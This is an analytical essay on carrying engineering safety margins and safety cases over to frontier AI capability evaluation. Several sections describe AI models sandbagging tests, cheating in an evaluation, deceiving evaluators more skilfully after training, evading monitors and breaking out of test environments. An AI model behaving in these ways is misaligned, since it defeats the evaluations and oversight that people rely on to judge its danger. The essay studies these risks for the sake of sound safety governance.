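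The gains from different enhancements could well be correlated, since a model that plans well over long tasks is likely to benefit from both tools and a larger budget. That would raise the margin. But enhancements may also overlap, making their combined gain smaller than the product of their separate gains, which would lower the margin. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain is much lower than the product, but found too few studies that measured enhancements both separately and together. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

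#### A stable distribution

The yield strength of steel changed slowly enough for Galambos to use measurements from many years, but AISI finds that newer AI models gain more than older ones from the same increase in budget. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at AISI's larger budget than at its smaller one. A margin based on last year's models would therefore be too small for this year's, even if last year's measurements were perfect.

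The compute-equivalent gain of a training method also depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function of the amount of computation, because a method with a 2x gain for a small model may have a larger gain for a large one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly distinguishes improvements that help at every scale from those that don't. Developers therefore can't find the gain for a much larger model by testing only small ones.

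The missed gain also grows after the test if the model stays available. An attacker with a copy of the weights can apply methods that researchers publish two years after the test. The distribution of missed gains would therefore have to specify a date, much as American boiler inspectors had to know a boiler's age.

#### A known tail

The 1 in 740 chance assumes a normal curve, which is a guess. If 95% of models follow the distribution with s = 2, but 5% are unusually responsive to some new technique and have s = 16, the chance of exceeding the 20x margin rises only modestly, from 1 in 44 to about 1 in 27. But the chance of exceeding the 40x margin rises from 1 in 740 to about 1 in 80.

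Ruling this out would take a lot of data. A developer could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 model in 44 exceeds the 20x margin (β = 2) only after about 130 models in a row had stayed within it. For 1 in 740 (β = 3), it would take about 2,200. McFadyen and colleagues studied twelve models from only two companies, and each company's successive models resemble each other. A β of 2 is perhaps the most anyone could check in the next few years, and a β of 3 would be notional, like the figures in the 1980 load study.

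#### A scale that tracks danger

The margin assumes that a model with 20 times less training compute is reliably less dangerous, but training compute is becoming a poorer guide to danger. According to a headline summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training of a smaller model. A rule based on raw training compute would have ranked GPT-5 as the safer model.

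Effective compute corrects for better methods, but the correction is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists three estimates under which the compute needed for a given ability halves every six to eight months, or improves roughly 3x to 4x a year. It also questions what such estimates measure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, estimates about 60x a year by comparing the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. That result depends partly on the subjective weight given to each level.

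These rates change how long a margin lasts:

| Growth in raw compute, per year | Improvement in methods, per year | Time represented by 20x | Time represented by 80x |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5x | None | 1.9 years | 2.7 years |
| 5x | 3x | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |
| 5x | 60x | 6 months | 9 months |

The last row probably exaggerates how fast the leading models improve, since the 60x figure measures how quickly cheaper models catch up. That figure is more relevant to how soon many people could train a model of a given ability.

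Even a perfect measure of general ability might not track a specific danger. In the 2023 review, search tools and a calculator gave a gain of more than 20x on some tests and none on translation. A margin set from an average over all tests would be too small if the dangerous task resembles the first kind, and would delay useful models for no benefit if it resembles translation. A developer would need to measure performance on tasks close to the danger itself, as the notched-bar test did for ship steel.

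#### Deliberate underperformance

The formula treats whatever the test missed as random scatter, like the difference between one steel bar and the next. A model that recognises a test and holds back on purpose would violate that assumption. It might hold back mainly on tests of dangerous abilities, so its results on other tests wouldn't reveal this. Repeating the test wouldn't help, since every run could be low for the same reason. A more capable model might also hide more, which would make the missed gain largest close to the threshold.

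The cheating METR found in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was aimed at raising scores, and the evaluation doesn't show that the model hid its ability. But METR observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment. It also warned that later models might show much less bad behaviour because they have learned to avoid detection. No choice of s covers that possibility, because s comes from the spread of past results, which would not reveal ability that a model had successfully hidden.

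## The dispute over carrying engineering margins across to AI

Writers who want governments to regulate AI like nuclear power or aviation mostly want to copy those industries' regulators, inspections and burden of proof. Safety factors play little part in their proposals, so an objection that rules out copying those factors may only slightly weaken the case for copying an inspectorate.

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written by Behrens and Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, compared AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In those four industries, according to Özcan's summary of the study, a government agency commonly decides how much risk is acceptable, the developer has to show that a product is safe enough, and inspectors check it at the start and again later. AI developers mostly governed themselves, watching for loosely defined warning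 signs and then perhaps taking loosely defined action. The European code of practice narrows this gap but does not specify how large the margin should be. Before the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, the Centre called for international standards on acceptable AI risk. Its approach would therefore adopt the other industries' process and their use of a risk limit, but governments would still have to choose the value of that limit.

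In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, Keith Lindsey borrows institutions for AI from the American steamboat Acts, but he does not ask for a safety factor. He wants detailed technical rules, a central body with technical expertise, and control over how people use AI as well as how companies build it. The 1871 Act controlled use in a similar way by letting inspectors limit how many passengers a steamboat carried. Lindsey also points to the American nuclear regulator's resident inspectors, who have offices at the plants but report to independent regional administrators.

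*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. A fairly new group of these works covers domestic safety rules. Wasil and colleagues would require developers to show that certain risks are below preset limits. Trout looks to nuclear liability law, which often makes a plant's operator responsible for accidents and requires insurance. Others would let private auditors check a company's management and security but have a public body take part directly in the most safety-critical model evaluations.

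Critics often say that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. Hatz answers that the comparison can supply concepts, provide warnings from failed policies, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if the two are not closely alike. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly would require much more similarity. Applying an engineering safety factor to AI would be that kind of transfer, because the factor's value depends on the loads, materials and failures that engineers had in mind.

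### No agreed unit of capability

Engineers who disagree about a factor of safety still measure stress in the same units, such as pounds per square inch. California's lawmakers had no comparable unit for AI when they wrote S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Lindsey objects that both figures measure what goes into a model. He compares the bill to a 1906 American law that required drug companies to list their ingredients truthfully but still let them make false claims about what their medicines could cure.

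A safety margin would not have fixed California's computation threshold. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released after the veto, took an estimated 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, yet on one benchmark it outscored leading models from only a few months earlier. Dividing the threshold by 5 would have set the limit at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, still almost seven times the computation that R1 used. The cost threshold would also have become less effective over time. In one projection that Lindsey cites, the price of 10<sup>26</sup> operations falls from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, when a developer could exceed the computation limit but remain exempt because its costs were too low.

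The best reply to the objection is that engineers have also worked without a proper unit. The notched-bar test for ship steel had no theory behind its limit of 15 foot-pounds, but it measured something close to the actual failure. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, specialists in safety-critical software, recommend another way around the problem, which is to find a "viability domain", a range of conditions in which a system stays safe even if nobody fully understands its parts. For example, operators can monitor a reactor core through a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity.

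A company that runs AI agents could limit how much money they can spend or which computers they can reach, and an inspector could check those limits without measuring the model's ability. The limits would help only while the company controls the model, because someone who steals the weights can ignore them. Setting them would also require knowing how much access is dangerous. Reactor operators know which temperatures damage the fuel, but nobody has a comparable figure for an AI agent's permissions.

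### No record of failures

At the Paris summit, the British AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together people from AI companies, the nuclear industry and aviation to discuss thresholds. An account on the OECD's website, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, includes a section headed "Beware the analogy". Participants doubted that anyone could set limits for AI like those in aviation, because AI systems are new, keep changing and have many uses, and there is little data on past incidents. Koessler and colleagues see the poor understanding of why these systems fail as a further reason not to rely on risk estimates alone.

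A former ExxonMobil engineer makes the same contrast in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, writing that safety engineers usually have years or decades of records and detailed models of how an industrial process goes wrong, while "Frontier AI labs have benchmarks."

Some participants in Paris replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Boiler codes also came before a full theory of why boilers burst. But boiler makers had many failures to learn from, and because each explosion was a local disaster, the owners of other boilers survived to change their practices. The explosion reports were unreliable, however, and insurers' engineers learned more by going inside boilers that had not yet exploded.

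Nuclear engineers had far fewer accidents to study, but they could use physics to work out what was possible. The MIRI essay gives the example of Manhattan Project scientists who worried that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, and who understood the physical laws well enough to calculate the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example from civil nuclear power. A reactor can't explode like a nuclear bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material, and they consider this argument much stronger than one that such an explosion is improbable. Engineers can therefore set limits early if theory makes up for a lack of experience, but AI developers have no comparable theory of what a model can do.

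Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours did not come from counting crashes either. Demonstrating it by flying alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Bloomfield and Rushby credit a slow, expensive process of analysing hazards, writing safety requirements, and checking that the finished system meets them. They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure in that last step. The errors came earlier, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the danger from a single faulty sensor. If a government wrote "one in a billion" into an AI rule, the number would not be believable without similar work behind it.

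### Whether near misses could supply the record

Koessler and colleagues call for data on near misses so that developers can learn from them before a disaster. Ortega, whose work Hatz also reviews, suggests that developers decide in advance which events they must report.

Evaluators have already published a few results from 2026 that could start such a record, including GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores and METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both examples show how much a measurement can depend on the method, and it didn't take an accident to find this out.

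An incident report is useful for setting a capability margin only if it includes what earlier tests had predicted. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and into another company's computers. An account of how it got out helps engineers fix the weakness it used. Someone writing a safety code also needs to know which hacking tasks the model had failed before, with what tools and budget, and how much harder the real break-in was than those tasks.

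A modest number of such reports could help developers set a margin. The earlier calculation gave a margin of 20x if tests typically underestimate capability by a factor of 5 and the scatter factor is 2. If the median were already known, 30 independent cases would be enough to estimate the scatter and put that margin between about 15x and 32x, with 95% confidence. But developers are more likely to notice and report large underestimates than small ones, and several models from one company are not independent cases. Developers would also learn very little from 30 ordinary cases about the rare model that far exceeds its test results, which is the most important case for the margin to cover.

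Trout's proposal on liability could help. British insurers inspected boilers because they had to pay for explosions, and an insurer with money at stake would have a reason to ask AI developers about their near misses. The insurer would still have trouble pricing a catastrophe that has never happened.

### A product that changes faster than its code

Lindsey draws a warning about early numbers from British traffic law. In 1865 Parliament limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles per hour, or 2 in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Lindsey finds no scientific basis for the speeds. Members of Parliament had proposed that the flag-bearer walk at most 60 yards ahead, at least 100, at most 100, or directly in front of the vehicle.

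The lawmakers were thinking of steam traction engines that could weigh 14 tons, but the same limits applied to the one-ton motor cars of the 1890s. Parliament did not drop the flag requirement and raise the limit to 14 miles per hour until 1896. Many people have blamed these laws for Britain losing its early lead in cars. Lindsey reports this claim without trying to prove it. The French boiler rule is a reason to be cautious about it, since steam engines spread quickly while that rule was in force.

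In Lindsey's two histories, the steamboat Acts improved as Congress made them more specific, but the road laws failed because they were specific about the wrong things. He recommends involving technical experts and reviewing the rules regularly. S.B. 1047 did this only in part, because it let a state agency revise the computation threshold from 2027 but gave it no similar power to lower the cost threshold.

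Code writers can work faster than Parliament did. ASME used code cases to change its rules between editions, and safety engineers are now trying to automate more of the process. Bloomfield and Rushby took part in a programme, funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, that developed tools for adding new test results to a safety argument when a system changes. They say some of the tools are immature, but think the work shows that more automation is feasible.

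Faster revision is not enough, because a committee that can change a number in a week still has to learn what the new number should be. Anthropic found that more powerful models were available by the time its laboratory studies finished. Developers could shorten the studies, which would weaken the evidence, or slow the releases, which would be expensive. If they did neither, they would be applying evidence from older models to newer ones.

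### Attackers, and models that react to tests

A structural engineer's load factor covers variation in loads that don't respond to the design, such as snow, which falls on strong and weak roofs alike. But people who want to misuse an AI model look for its weaknesses and try one method after another until something works, so the average attempt is a poor guide to the danger.

Engineers of nuclear plants and financial systems already define a "design basis threat", the worst attack that a system must withstand, much as nuclear engineers choose the largest credible tsunami for a coastal reactor. For AI, the threat might be a team of ten skilled people with $1 million and six months. Evaluators could then give their own team the same resources and see what it gets out of the model. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a version of this idea, which referred to attackers' realistic resources without fixing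 an amount.

This reply is strong because it replaces a vague question about the most that anyone could do with one that people can test. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the threat. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that for AI it may be difficult to list enough kinds of threat to cover the real possibilities, and they want systems to be resilient against threats beyond the chosen ones. Attackers' methods also improve after the test.

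The reply doesn't cover a model that changes its behaviour because of the test. The MIRI essay explains this problem using a distinction from refineries between evident and hidden failures. A flat tyre on a moving car is evident because the driver soon notices it, while a flat spare stays hidden until an emergency. If a test catches a model deceiving its evaluators, the failure is evident. If the developer then trains the model to pass that test, the training may remove the deception, or it may teach the model to deceive more skilfully. The second outcome turns an evident failure into a hidden one, and the improved test result makes the model look safer.

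As a partial answer, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a separate guard, a simpler program that checks each action before it takes effect. They compare relying on adjustments to the model itself with "the fox guarding the henhouse". The guard works best where checking is easier than doing the task. It can reliably block payments above $500, but judging whether a long research plan is dangerous may require a program about as capable as the model. Developers could instead have a second, different model check the first, but the two may share a weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby are confident that such diversity improves reliability, but find it very difficult to say by how much in any particular system.

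### Harms too large to learn from

According to the MIRI essay, the highest risk that a well-run refinery routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton had decided to leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. The lower survey figure is about 17,000 times that limit.

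The comparison is rough, as the engineer concedes. The survey covered a whole field over an unstated period, while the refinery figure is annual and covers a single source of risk. The 5% is also an opinion about something that has never happened. But the engineer's main point holds even if the 5% is far off. By the essay's guesses, an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and huge investment in research on controlling AI would cut it by another factor of 10. Even the most optimistic of these guesses, combined, would bring 5% down only to 1 in 20,000, about 17 times Compton's limit. The engineer knows of no major developer that has published an estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards.

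A defender of the engineering approach can answer that nuclear plants and refineries also face accidents too severe to learn from by trial and error, and use several layers of protection to prevent them. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts, and engineers can calculate this by measuring only the 1-in-100 rates.

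This argument depends mostly on the safeguards being independent. If one fault disables all three safeguards once in 1,000 attempts, the disaster happens about once in 1,000 attempts, however good each safeguard is. An AI company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, use a second model to monitor the conversation, and check its customers' identities. A cleverly disguised request could get past both the model and the monitor. Companies can test for such shared weaknesses, but they can't assume there are none.

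The objection is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Some participants in the Paris discussion warned against applying one standard everywhere, because cybercrime is an established problem while the risks from autonomous AI are more novel. Small computer attacks happen constantly, so evaluators could compare their predictions with what criminals manage to do, as boiler inspectors compared their rules with explosions. Evaluators cannot wait for a series of small examples when the danger is a pathogen that could cause a pandemic or a model that escapes human control.

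Bloomfield and Rushby suggest studying ordinary uses of AI in detail to find out whether current checking methods are good enough. Such studies would be useful, and the harm from everyday AI matters in itself. But they also say that methods suitable for everyday reliability don't scale up to critical systems, so a good record with office software would be weak evidence about extreme risks.

### Safety cases as an alternative

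A safety case (or assurance case) is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they recommend a stricter version for AI. The writer of the case divides the main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. If all the smaller claims are true, the main claim must also be true.

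For example, a company might claim that it can offer a model to the public without greatly helping people to break into computer networks. The argument could rest on three smaller claims:

1. The model can't carry out a serious attack by itself, even with good tools and a large budget.
2. The company's monitoring will catch most people who use the model for parts of an attack.
3. Nobody will steal the weights while the model is still dangerous enough to matter.

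This has clear advantages over a fixed buffer. The company can rely on monitoring where its evidence about ability is weak, and a reviewer can see which claim the conclusion depends on most. The author also records doubts, such as the possibility that the model recognised the test and held back. Bloomfield and Rushby call these "defeaters", and the author has to refute each one or openly accept the remaining risk. A developer applying a 6x buffer did not have to record such doubts.

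But the case still needs the same knowledge as a fixed margin. Suppose the evidence for the first claim is that the model failed all 40 tasks in a hacking test. This shows what happened in the test, while the claim is about what an attacker could do later. Bloomfield and Rushby say AI evaluation lacks the theories needed to go "from something measured to something useful". Here, such a theory would have to account for how much ability the test missed, the M in T/M. They think random testing and experts' attempts to provoke bad behaviour give very low confidence when nobody understands in detail how the system works.

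Doubts about the evidence also add up. If a case depends on five claims and the author is 95% sure of each, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. A long, careful argument can therefore deserve less confidence than any of its parts. Bloomfield and Rushby separate confidence in the argument from the claimed failure rate, because a claim of one failure in a million gives little assurance if the argument behind it has a one in four chance of being wrong.

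Whoever writes the case usually wants the system approved. Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards, and find that such cases are often used less sceptically in AI than they would like. One remedy they suggest is a counter-case, in which someone argues that the system is unsafe. Anthropic's 2024 policy already relied on written arguments, but the company's own officers judged them. New Zealand's inspectors had to judge such arguments about unfamiliar walls, and their independence alone did not equip them to do so.

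Some researchers hope to replace weak evidence with mathematical proof. A 2024 proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI would combine a formal description of safe behaviour, a model of the world, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Bloomfield and Rushby treat it as an exception to the generally weak methods they found, but say it covers only three of the eight steps in developing a critical system. The proposal does not explicitly cover hazard analysis or checking that the safety requirements are the right ones, which is where aircraft makers have gone wrong.

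A safety case can also include fixed numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby want cases to reuse standard arguments, ideally ones that reviewers have approved in advance, much as American engineers now choose from prequalified steel joints. If researchers had established how much a certain kind of test misses, a developer could cite that figure and its conditions instead of defending its own estimate. The reviewer would then only have to check that the conditions applied.
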